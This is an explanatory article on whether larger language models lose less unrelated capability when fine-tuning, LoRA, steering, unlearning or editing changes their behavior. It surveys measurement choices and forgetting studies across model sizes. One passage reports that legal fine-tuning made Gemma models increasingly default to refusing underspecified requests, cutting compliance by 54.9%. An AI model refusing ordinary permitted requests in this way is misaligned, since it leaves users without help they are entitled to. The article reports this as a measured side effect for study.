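# How model scale changes the capability cost of targeted behavior change

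## Ways of changing a model's behavior, and what they can cost

The capability cost of changing a language model's behavior is the loss of abilities that the change was not meant to affect. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to refuse requests for weapons instructions and then find that it has also become worse at arithmetic. Researchers have documented such losses in many individual models. They have less often compared models of different sizes, which is the only way to determine whether the loss shrinks, grows or stays the same as models get larger.

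A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count, usually in the billions, is the model's scale. Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token over an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Developers often release several sizes together as a model family, such as Meta's Llama 2, which runs from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Families are convenient for studying scale because models from different developers differ in much more than size. Kalajdzievski (2024) used a single base model in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* because differences in pretraining can outweigh the effect of parameter count.

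### The interventions

An intervention is any deliberate change to the behavior of a trained model. Its dose is how strongly the developer applies it, for example the number of training steps or facts edited.

In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset that demonstrates the desired behavior, and every parameter can change. The data can be example answers (instruction fine-tuning) or pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference optimization), and this choice strongly affects how much capability the model loses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal and medical material and tested them on 28 benchmarks before and after. In a check under matched training conditions, instruction fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.7% on average and preference optimization by less than 3%.

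Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank r, the width of the thin side, sets how much the add-on can express. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 16, B and A together have about 131,000, less than 1% of that. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. It rests on the hypothesis that even a complex model needs only a simple change to learn a new task. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on datasets of the usual size but falls behind once the data exceed what the add-on can store.

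A steering vector changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, without changing its parameters. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built these vectors from multiple-choice questions, appending either the answer that shows a behavior or the answer that shows its opposite. They recorded the activations at one layer for both versions and averaged the difference over many pairs. Adding the resulting vector at every token of a reply pushes the model toward the behavior, and subtracting it pushes the model away. With a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) added, Llama 2 7B responded favorably to a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal, but with the vector subtracted, it rejected the proposal and mentioned sugar and fat. A multiplier on the vector controls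 the strength of the effect. Large multipliers made the text visibly worse, so the researchers limited the range they used.

Unlearning aims to remove something the model picked up in training, such as private data or hazardous instructions. The developer specifies a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, on which performance should hold. TOFU, a common benchmark, builds these sets from questions about invented authors. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes its two scores. Model utility, which tracks damage, is a harmonic mean of several results on material the model should keep, so one bad result can lower the whole score sharply. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model's output on the forget set with that of a model trained without it. A high value means the test did not detect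 a difference between the two. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argue that the forget and retain sets in existing benchmarks overlap too little, which makes unlearning look easier than it is.

Factual editing is even narrower. The developer picks one association, such as who runs a particular company, and computes a small change to a few weight matrices so that the model gives a new answer. A single edit changes the model very little, but the changes accumulate over many edits. Editing also overlaps with unlearning. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to unlearn a tenth of the TOFU dataset with one edit per prompt.

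### Measuring the damage

The most common measure of lost ability is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law. ARC has 7,787 grade-school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model reads a description of an everyday event and picks the most plausible of several continuations.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. MMLU therefore cannot show a capability loss in a model that already scores at that level, which is a problem with small models. In *Deep Noir* (2026), models of about 1 billion parameters scored 22 to 29% before any steering. Steering them toward spam then changed MMLU by −9.5% in one model and +8.5% in another, which is probably mostly noise.

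The question format also affects how large a capability loss appears. Panickssery and colleagues rewrote MMLU with two options per question and reported the average probability the model gave the correct one. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 0.63 without steering and 0.57 in the worst of fourteen steered runs, which subtracted a hallucination vector. Guessing would average 0.5, so that run lost nearly half of the model's margin over guessing, although the researchers concluded that steering does not significantly affect MMLU performance.

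Many of a model's answers can also change while its accuracy barely moves. When Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 6,400 instruction examples, its ARC accuracy fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions.

Cross-entropy loss is a more sensitive measure, because a rise on ordinary text can reveal damage before any multiple-choice answer changes. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and it is measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 nats on that token, while a model that gives it one quarter scores 1.39. Lower is better. Kalajdzievski's variant replaces the actual next token with the one the original model predicted, so it measures drift from the original model whether or not that model was right. Its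 drawback is that it also counts improvements as forgetting.

Neither measure involves reading what the model writes, so researchers usually have another language model grade the output. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate coherence from 1 to 5, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to rate fluency from 0 to 2. Such ratings catch failures that exams miss. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the text of Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence under strong steering while its MMLU score hardly moved, presumably because picking an option demands much less than writing a paragraph. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, where models reasoned in writing before answering, coherence and accuracy fell together, although the correlation across individual responses was only about 0.3. To catch such failures after unlearning,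 *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) scored repetitiveness and response quality alongside MMLU.

### Knowledge and disposition

A model's knowledge is what it can state or work out when it tries. A disposition is what it tends to do by default, such as refusing, flattering or answering briefly. The two can differ, just as a shop assistant in Montreal who greets every customer in English may speak perfect French. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the words capability and propensity. They point out that more capability does not hurt on a task, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong: an agent with too little risk aversion is reckless, and one with too much is paralysed. A shift in disposition is therefore a cost only relative to what somebody wanted.

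Thede and colleagues use separate groups of tests for what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. Scores in one group can change without matching changes in another. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 Next gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while its answers became 4.3% less wordy. But its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%, so the general-knowledge score did not reflect all of its competence.

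If a model stops answering medical questions after fine-tuning on something else, it may have lost the facts or become unwilling to give them. If it is only unwilling, a different prompt may bring the answers back, or the model may still assign a high probability to the right answer while writing a refusal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that failing a test does not prove a capacity absent. Such reluctance appeared in Thede and colleagues' legal experiments, where instruction fine-tuning cut the Gemma models' compliance with underspecified requests by 54.9% as they increasingly defaulted to refusal.

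A model that isn't refusing to answer may still be unable to retrieve facts that remain in its parameters. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The experimenters then briefly retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Since this retraining could not teach the facts in the tested half, a good score would mean that those facts had survived, and the experimenters concluded that they had.

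In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones only. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly eroded. They traced the collapse to a shift that moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The shift favors answers that are common in the new data over the old answers, but it leaves the old facts distinct from one another. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse. The later erosion came from changes to individual facts, which accumulated and did not reverse. A medical score taken at one moment cannot distinguish the collapse from the erosion. The difference matters to a developer because brief retraining can restore access to facts that survive but cannot bring back facts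 that are gone.

### The cost curve

A cost curve plots the ability lost against the amount of intended change achieved, with one point for each dose. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) drew such curves for Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. In one experiment, they trained the model on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. They measured the intended change by the model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and the lost ability by the drop in average accuracy on three commonsense tests, including HellaSwag and ARC.

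| Training on 20 billion tokens of code | Programming problems solved | Average on the three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 61.7% |

LoRA forgot less here, but it also learned less. Full fine-tuning had already reached 21.8% on the programming problems after 4 billion tokens, so it is fairer to compare LoRA with that earlier model, which had forgotten less. Across all the plotted points, Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning still appeared to forget more at any given level of programming skill. In continued training on mathematical text, the two methods had roughly the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, until full fine-tuning learned more with no extra forgetting.

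The relationship between the strength of a behavior change and the resulting loss of capability varies between studies. Kalajdzievski found that forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, and that changing the LoRA rank moved the model along the same line. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that side effects generally grew with steering strength, though weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. No steering method they tested changed the target behavior more than a carefully written prompt did without also doing more damage overall.

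A figure for capability loss is nearly useless without the method and strength of the intervention. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used modest steering strengths, which reduced MMLU scores by at most 2.25 points in any of 11 models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty led to a 16-point loss, while another kept the loss within about 3 points. Comparisons between model sizes need the same care, because a larger model that loses less capability may simply have changed its behavior less.

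### Why size matters

Most experiments on capability cost use models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to run a full set of doses, methods and tests at that size. According to Thinking Machines, today's leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. A trillion parameters is more than 100 times the size of the larger Gemma model that Yang and colleagues tested, and about 12 times the size of Qwen 3 Next, the largest model Thede and colleagues trained. A developer who reads that a method lowers capability by three points at 7 billion parameters has to guess how much it will lower capability in the model that people actually use, and that guess depends on how the loss changes with size.

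The same behavior change could cost a larger model either less capability or more. Hu and colleagues' LoRA paper found that an add-on of rank one or two could be enough for GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288. If a behavior change needs an update of roughly the same small size in any model, it should disturb a smaller share of a larger one, which may also have spare capacity. But a larger model has more to lose. A model that scores 85% on MMLU can fall a long way, while one that scores at chance cannot get worse at it. The larger model's advantage may also include rare facts and delicate skills that a crude change would damage first. In early evidence that larger models lose more, Luo and colleagues (2023, cited by Kalajdzievski) reported that they forgot more under fine-tuning.

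## What it means for a change to cost less in a larger model

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that larger models forget more, but this result depends on two choices they made. They gave every model the same training, rather than training each one until its behavior had changed by the same amount. They also measured forgetting as a percentage of the starting score, and other units rank the same models differently.

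### Cost at matched effect

Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters to refuse harmful requests, using dose d. The intended effect, b_N(d), is how far the behavior moved, say a rise of 30 points in the percentage of such requests that the model refuses. The capability loss, c_N(d), is how far something else fell, say 3 points on MMLU. The cost at matched effect is the loss at whatever dose produces a chosen effect b:

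C_N(b) = c_N(d), for the dose d at which b_N(d) = b

C_N(b) is the height of the cost curve at b. If several recipes produce b, for example a few steps at a high learning rate or many at a low one, C_N(b) is the smallest capability loss among them. If no recipe produces b, C_N(b) is undefined, because the method cannot change that model's behavior that much. A change costs less in a larger model if C_N(b) falls as N rises. This can be true for small changes and false for large ones, so comparing models at a single value of b is not enough.

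Models also differ in how they behave before any intervention. If a small model refuses 30% of harmful requests and a large one refuses 60%, raising both to 90% takes a change of 60 percentage points in the small model and 30 in the large one. The large model might then lose less capability only because it needed a smaller change. A matched-effect comparison holds the amount of change equal. A developer who only needs the 90% refusal rate may reasonably prefer to compare models at the same final level, but the result then depends on both how much capability a given change removes and where each model started.

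### Same dose, same effect or same budget

The figures in this table are invented. Two models undergo the same training, and the developer measures both at three doses.

| Training steps | Small model: effect | Small model: points lost | Large model: effect | Large model: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 3 |
| 400 | 60 | 8 | 70 | 6 |

At the same number of steps, the large model always loses less capability than the small one. But to reach the same effect of 30 points, the large model needs 200 steps and loses 3 points of capability, while the small model needs 100 steps and loses 2. At 200 steps, the large model loses less than the small one partly because its behavior has changed less.

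A developer can also set a limit on capability loss and compare the largest effect each model reaches within it. With a limit of 6 points, the large model reaches an effect of 70 and the small one about 55 (interpolated between rows). With a limit of 3 points, the small model reaches about 40 and the large one only 30. The two loss curves cross at an effect slightly above 50, so the small model loses less capability below that effect and the large model loses less above it. If the curves did not cross, comparing at a fixed loss and comparing at a matched effect would always favor the same model, since both comparisons use the same two curves. Comparing at the same dose could still favor the other model.

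Each rule suits a different decision. Comparing models at the same dose helps a developer predict what will happen when reusing a recipe that worked on a smaller model. A loss budget suits a company that will not release a model that has lost more than a point or two, and wants to know how much it can change the model's behavior within that limit. Only comparing at matched effect measures how much capability is lost for the same change in behavior, so it bears most directly on whether larger models lose less when their behavior is changed.

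Most published comparisons give both models the same dose, but some still show which model would lose less capability at matched effect. If the large model changed at least as much as the small one and lost less, it would also lose less at matched effect, provided that loss rises with effect. Lowering its dose until the two effects were equal would only reduce its loss further. If it changed less and lost less, or changed more and lost more, the comparison doesn't show which model would lose less at matched effect. Studies that report the loss without the effect don't show this either.

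The same nominal dose can also differ in strength between models. A given steering coefficient makes a smaller relative change in a model with larger activations. Developers usually pretrain larger models at lower learning rates, and often keep that difference in fine-tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, each at one thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate. That peak was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones, so the smaller models were fine-tuned at more than three times the learning rate. The researchers compared the models at the point where each had its lowest loss on unseen text from the new domain, rather than after equal numbers of steps. This is a fair comparison of finished products, because a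 sensible practitioner would stop at roughly that point, but the models have then learned different amounts, and the larger ones have usually learned more.

### Starting levels and floors

Which model loses more capability can depend on how the loss is measured, even when the developer has made the same change in behavior in both. Suppose that after the change, a small model falls from 40% to 30% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, and a large model falls from 70% to 55%. The large model loses more percentage points (15 versus 10), but the small model loses a larger share of its score above guessing (two-thirds versus one-third).

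| Unit | Small model | Large model | Which loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 15 | Large |
| Drop relative to the starting score | 25% | 21% | Small |
| Share of above-chance accuracy | 67% | 33% | Small |

The last row follows because the small model started 15 points above chance and lost 10, while the large one started 45 points above chance and lost 15.

The drop in percentage points is what matters to a user, because it is how many more questions out of a hundred the model will now get wrong. The share of above-chance accuracy lost is closer to what a researcher wants to know, which is how much of the ability the intervention destroyed. On a multiple-choice test, the relative drop mixes the two awkwardly because its denominator includes lucky guesses. On a test where guessing scores nothing, such as writing a program that works, it is identical to the share. None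 of these units is enough to decide which model to deploy afterwards. In this example the choice is easy, since the large model at 55% still beats the small one before any intervention.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction for guessing more explicit by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Accuracy a is then the known share plus 1/k of the rest, so the known share is (ka − 1)/(k − 1). By this formula, the small model knew 20% of the answers before the intervention and about 7% after it, while the large model went from 60% to 40%. The proportions lost are again two thirds and one third. The small model could forget at most the 20% of answers it knew at the start, so if the intervention is harsh enough, a comparison in points will make it look less damaged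 than the large model.

If researchers don't correct for guessing, small models look too robust when measured by the drop in points, but too forgetful when measured by counting individual questions. Harmon and colleagues define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, on the grounds that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. Some of these flips happen only because the model guessed correctly the first time and wrongly the second. In the invented example, 20% of the small model's answers were lucky guesses at the start, and it got 70% of questions wrong at the end. If its guesses before and after were independent, chance alone would flip about 14% of all questions from right to wrong, compared with 4.5% for the large model. Harmon and colleagues subtract these expected flips. Their correction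 assumes that models guess evenly among the options and that guesses before and after training are independent, and a model that always picks option A when it is unsure violates both assumptions.

Psychologists have argued over the same problem in people. According to the review *Measuring forgetting*, Slamecka and McElree had volunteers study lists of words and sentences either once or three times, then tested them immediately, after one day and after five days. Extra study raised the starting scores but had little effect on the rate of forgetting, and they concluded that experimenters need not equate initial learning. Loftus objected with a model based on radioactive decay. In one half-life, 1,000 grams of an isotope lose 500 grams and 100 grams lose 50. The larger amount loses ten times as much, although it is no less stable. In 2022, Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues still described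 the earlier findings as unclear in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*.

### The early finding that larger models forget more

Luo and colleagues studied four sizes of BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual, instruction-tuned models, ranging from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. They trained each model on five writing tasks in succession: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions about a passage, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines under constraints. During each task, the model saw no data from the earlier ones. Every size had the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. The researchers did not adjust the training to make the models learn the new tasks equally well, so this is a same-dose comparison. The dose may still have differed somewhat, because they trained the models of around 1 billion parameters on half as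 many GPUs with the same batch size per GPU, which would have given those models about twice as many updates.

Their forgetting score is a relative drop. If R₀ is a model's score on a test before any of this training and R_m is its score after the m-th task, then the drop at that stage is

(R₀ − R_m) / R₀ × 100%

and the forgetting score is the average of this over all five stages and over the tests in a category. It therefore describes the whole course of training and will usually be lower than the drop at the end. For domain knowledge, which they tested with the four subject groups of MMLU, the score rose with every step up in size. The last column of the table is an addition to their results. It gives the score that each model would have received if it had fallen to pure guessing at the first task and stayed there.

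| BLOOMZ model | MMLU before | MMLU after five tasks | Forgetting score | Score for a fall to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.19% | 23.84% | 9.54% | 8.1% |
| 1.7B | 28.72% | 24.52% | 10.72% | 13.0% |
| 3B | 30.04% | 24.29% | 14.63% | 16.8% |
| 7.1B | 33.08% | 25.61% | 18.37% | 24.4% |

The four models' scores spanned almost 6 points at the start, but all finished within 2 points of one another, at about the level of guessing. When a treatment drives every model to the same floor, the one that started highest must show the largest drop, whatever its resistance to forgetting. The smallest model had only 2.2 points of above-chance accuracy to lose, so it could not have scored near 18% without falling well below chance. As a share of above-chance accuracy, the three smaller models lost everything and the 7.1B model lost about 92%. If anything, this reverses the ranking, although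 the 0.6 points that the 7.1B model kept are too few to support a conclusion.

The other two categories are more useful because the models did not all end at the floor. Luo and colleagues tested reading comprehension with RACE, a set of four-option questions on passages from school examinations. The forgetting scores were 18.04%, 24.29%, 27.56% and 26.75% from the smallest model to the largest, so the rise had stopped by 3B. The models lost about 81%, 71%, 73% and 66% of their above-chance accuracy, so the larger models lost a smaller share than the smallest one. The reasoning category combined six tests with two to five options each, and guessing would average about 37% if all six count equally. The forgetting scores were 6.73%, 6.48%, 11.09% and 13.62%, but the models lost roughly 50%, 29%, 47% and 44% of their above-chance accuracy, which shows no trend with size.

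Starting level does not explain all the variation in their data. LLaMA 7B, an early model from Meta, began at 37.27% on MMLU and had a forgetting score of 34.57%. Alpaca 7B, which is the same model after general instruction fine-tuning, began slightly higher at 39.29% but had a forgetting score of only 18.14%. Its accuracy ended at 29.88%, still above chance, whereas LLaMA's ended at 24.05%. At a fixed size, the model's earlier training made a bigger difference to the forgetting score than the step from 1.1B to 7.1B did in BLOOMZ. But instruction fine-tuning was not always followed by less forgetting. BLOOMZ 7.1B forgot more than BLOOM 7.1B, the version without instruction fine-tuning, which had a forgetting score of 13.54%. BLOOMZ also started 3.7 points higher on MMLU.

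Luo and colleagues stated without qualification in their 2023 abstract that forgetting intensifies with scale, but they suggested in the body of the paper that stronger initial performance could be one reason. When they revised the paper for a journal, they moved this caveat into the abstract and added that Qwen2.5 instruction models from 3 to 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. This extends the finding to a newer family and doubles the largest size. The Qwen2.5 models also start far above chance on MMLU, which makes a common floor a less likely explanation unless the training was severe enough to wipe out nearly everything. However, the new results don't remove the difference in starting level, and they still compare models at the same dose.

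The results support their observation but mostly not their general conclusion. The larger BLOOMZ models did lose more points under one fixed and fairly harsh training sequence. A developer who had chosen the 7.1B model for its knowledge would have kept little of the advantage, because its MMLU lead over the 1.1B model shrank from 5.9 points to 1.8. But the results do not show that larger models are more fragile, since the measure would have produced much the same ranking if all four were equally fragile. Nor do they measure C_N(b), because nobody matched the models on what they had learned. They are also weak evidence about gentler training, which would have left the models further from the floor and might have ranked them differently.

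### Loss in nats and in pretraining compute

Measuring cost as a rise in cross-entropy loss avoids the floor set by guessing. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size Bethune and colleagues used, would have a loss of about 10.4 nats. Working language models have losses so far below this that ordinary fine-tuning rarely brings them near it. At any starting loss, a rise of 0.1 nats means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token has fallen by about 10%. A rise in nats therefore measures how much worse the model now predicts ordinary text.

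However, loss in nats does not directly measure what users experience, and averaging it over all text can hide a large decline in a rare skill. Loss can also rise because fine-tuning has changed a model's style but not its knowledge. For example, a chatbot trained to be terse will assign lower probability to long-winded web pages. Comparing model families is even harder, because models that divide text into different tokens have losses on different scales.

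The same rise in loss also undoes more training in a model that was further along in pretraining, because each additional reduction in loss takes more data than the last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the part of a model's loss that more data could remove is proportional to D^−0.3, where D is the number of pretraining tokens. If a model has 0.5 nats of this removable loss, a rise of 0.05 nats returns it to the loss it had after 73% of its pretraining. If it has only 0.2 nats, the same rise returns it to the loss it had after 48%.

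Equivalent pretraining compute expresses a drop in capability as an amount of pretraining undone. The researcher finds the point in pretraining at which the model had the same loss as it has after the intervention, and counts everything after that point as undone. Training compute is usually estimated as 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The result can be given as a share of the model's own pretraining or as an absolute amount, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Bethune and colleagues found that smaller models lost a greater share, up to 80%, while larger models lost more GPU-hours. This is almost unavoidable when models differ so much in pretraining compute. Their largest model took 7.62 × 10²⁰ operations to pretrain, about 600 times as many as the 1.25 × 10¹⁸ for their smallest. If the smallest lost 80% of its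 pretraining, the largest would lose the same number of operations by losing 0.13%.

The share of training compute lost measures how far the intervention has set the model back, and the absolute amount measures that setback in units of compute. The absolute amount may matter for budgeting, but it is nearly useless as evidence on whether larger models are easier to damage, because it grows with the compute originally used for training. It also overstates the compute needed for repair wherever brief retraining can restore access to the old facts, since that retraining may take a tiny fraction of the compute counted as lost.

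## Forgetting after fine-tuning, by model size

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that larger pretrained networks forget less, though it mostly tested image classifiers. A year later, Luo and colleagues reported that larger language models forget more. Later studies of language models have found less forgetting with size, no difference, or a mixture that depends on the ability tested. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the range of model sizes the studies cover and the units they use to measure forgetting.

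### Early evidence from image models

Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained networks of several sizes to sort about 14 million images into roughly 26,000 categories. They then taught each network two small tasks, first A and then B. Task A was to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and task B was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on A while the network learned B. They repeated the training on B at several learning rates and recorded both accuracies along the way. The best of these points show how much accuracy on A a network can keep at each level of accuracy on B, which makes it possible to compare forgetting between networks that have learned B equally well.

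The smallest vision transformer (an image network with the same basic architecture as a language model), with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% in accuracy on A, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. Residual networks, an older design, showed the same trend between 14.0 and 62.6 million parameters. The trend also appeared, less regularly, on tasks built from pictures of pets, flowers, birds, cars, clip art and house numbers.

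Larger networks also start out better at task A, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers trained some residual networks on A from scratch and stopped training the pretrained ones on A early, so that both groups started task B with the same accuracy on A. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones among them forgot least. Size made no clear difference among the networks trained from scratch.

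Their proposed explanation concerns how a network represents its inputs. Just before its output, the network turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers. Suppose that training on a truck adds a small multiple η of the truck's vector x_B to the weights of the output layer. The output for a cat with vector x_A then changes by η(x_A · x_B), which is zero if the two vectors are at right angles. The more nearly orthogonal the representations of two classes are, the less training on one disturbs the other. Ramasesh and colleagues measured this with a score called trace overlap:

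S = Tr(K_AB K_ABᵀ) / √(Tr(K_AA K_AAᵀ) · Tr(K_BB K_BBᵀ))

Here K_AB holds the dot product of every vector from class A with every vector from class B, and K_AA and K_BB do the same within each class. A score of 0 means the two sets of vectors are orthogonal. The average score between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a residual network trained from scratch and 0.466 in its pretrained counterpart. The overlap fell as pretrained networks got larger, but showed no clear trend with size in networks trained from scratch. This matches the pattern of forgetting, but it is a correlation. The researchers did not change the overlap directly to see whether forgetting changed too, and they offer it only as a partial explanation.

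A developer who fine-tunes a language model usually worries about losing abilities from pretraining, but the networks learned task A after pretraining. In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues also tested how well the networks could still sort images into the categories from pretraining, and found much larger losses than on task A.

| Network | Accuracy on original categories | After learning animals and vehicles | After learning house numbers |
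|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Transformer, 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Transformer, 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Residual, 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Residual, 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

With so many categories, random guessing would get almost none right, so the relative drop in accuracy is a fair measure of how much ability the training destroyed. After learning animals and vehicles, the smallest transformer had lost 32% of its original accuracy and the largest 10%. After learning house numbers, which resemble little in the pretraining data, the losses were 97% and 37%. Larger transformers forgot considerably less, but the residual networks, including one with more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest transformer, lost nearly all of their original accuracy after learning house numbers.

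The same paper includes a preliminary study of language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, trained on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on Wikipedia for 10,000. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size. This is weaker evidence than the image results because larger language models predict all text better, so their combined accuracy would rise even if models of every size forgot the same amount.

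### A formula for forgetting

Bethune and colleagues made the relationship between size and forgetting exact, at least for small language models. They carried out 1,500 fine-tuning runs, covering five model sizes, five amounts of data, twelve kinds of text (such as scientific papers, emails and computer code) and five mixtures of new and old data. In every run they tuned all the parameters. For each kind of text, they then fitted a formula for the model's loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

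L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

- L_before is the loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning, so everything after it is forgetting.
- D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. With more data, the model can train for longer before it starts to overfit, and it drifts further from where it began.
- N is the number of parameters, and α sets how quickly forgetting falls as N grows.
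- p is the fraction of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data, and B sets how much that helps.
- A and β are further constants for each kind of text.
- E is a small rise in loss that occurs at every size.

For scientific papers, A is 1,523, α is 0.74, β is 0.30, B is 544 and E is 0.06. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens and no pretraining text (p = 0), D^β is about 175. The smallest model has 41 million parameters, so N^α is about 430,000 and the middle term is 1,523 × 175 / 430,000, or 0.62. Adding E gives a loss increase of 0.68 nats, which roughly halves the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token. The largest model has 1.27 billion parameters, so N^α is about 5.5 million and the total loss increase is 0.11 nats, which lowers that probability by about 10%.

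Doubling the number of parameters cuts the middle term by 40% on scientific papers, and by 20% to 43% across the twelve kinds of text. Using ten times as much fine-tuning data doubles the term, and offsetting that would take about two and a half times as many parameters. E does not shrink with model size. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which they held constant during fine-tuning, above its final pretraining value. The higher rate undoes some of the benefit of gradually lowering the rate at the end of pretraining, and would do so even if the model trained only on more pretraining text.

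The higher learning rate of the three smaller models might also have made them forget more, regardless of their size. One of Bethune and colleagues' checks is evidence against this. They fitted the formula to only the three smaller models, with at most 3 million tokens, and used it to predict the losses of the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens. If the higher rate had caused much of the forgetting, these predictions should have been clearly too high. They were off by only 0.83% on average, but that is a percentage of the whole loss. If a model's loss is about 3 nats, the error is 0.025 nats, or nearly a quarter of the forgetting calculated above for the largest model. The check therefore makes a large effect of learning rate unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

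It is also unclear how much more the larger models learned, because the companion formula for loss on the new data leaves out the loss each model started from. The formula gives a final loss on scientific papers of about 1.78 nats for the largest model and about 2.16 for the smallest.

### Mixing in pretraining data

In ordinary fine-tuning, nothing in the training data rewards a model for remembering old material. Bethune and colleagues changed this by drawing a small fraction of the training examples from the pretraining text, so that the model minimizes

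(1 − p) × loss on the new data + p × loss on pretraining text

Mixing in pretraining data penalizes changes that improve the model on emails but make it much worse at everything else. At p = 1%, the factor 1 + Bp for scientific papers is 6.44, so the model forgets as little as one with 6.44 times as many parameters would without the mixed-in data. The predicted increase in loss drops from 0.68 to 0.22 nats in the smallest model and from 0.11 to 0.07 in the largest. Nearly all of the remaining 0.07 nats is the constant E. For mathematics problems, where B is 9,135, mixing in 1% has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 92.

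Mixing in very little pretraining text was enough to reduce forgetting. In one run, the model had seen about 600,000 tokens of it when it reached its best performance on the new data, after about 1,800 steps. Performance on the new data barely suffered, and when new data were scarce, the pretraining text sometimes improved it by reducing overfitting. At any one model size, then, mixing in pretraining text gave much the same behavior change with less forgetting, which makes this close to a matched-effect comparison.

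Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning also shrank the gap in forgetting between the smallest and largest models by about three quarters, because the smallest model forgot much more without it. Two studies could therefore disagree about the benefit of scale just because only one of them mixed in pretraining data. Many developers who adapt somebody else's model don't have access to its pretraining data, and Bethune and colleagues did not test whether similar public text would work as well.

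Small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress even in runs that included 1% pretraining text. Bethune and colleagues do not define progress. If it means training compute, the figure is compatible with a modest decline in ability. The smallest model's loss rose by only about 0.2 nats in such runs, according to the formula, and the last 0.2 nats of improvement in pretraining could easily have taken most of the compute.

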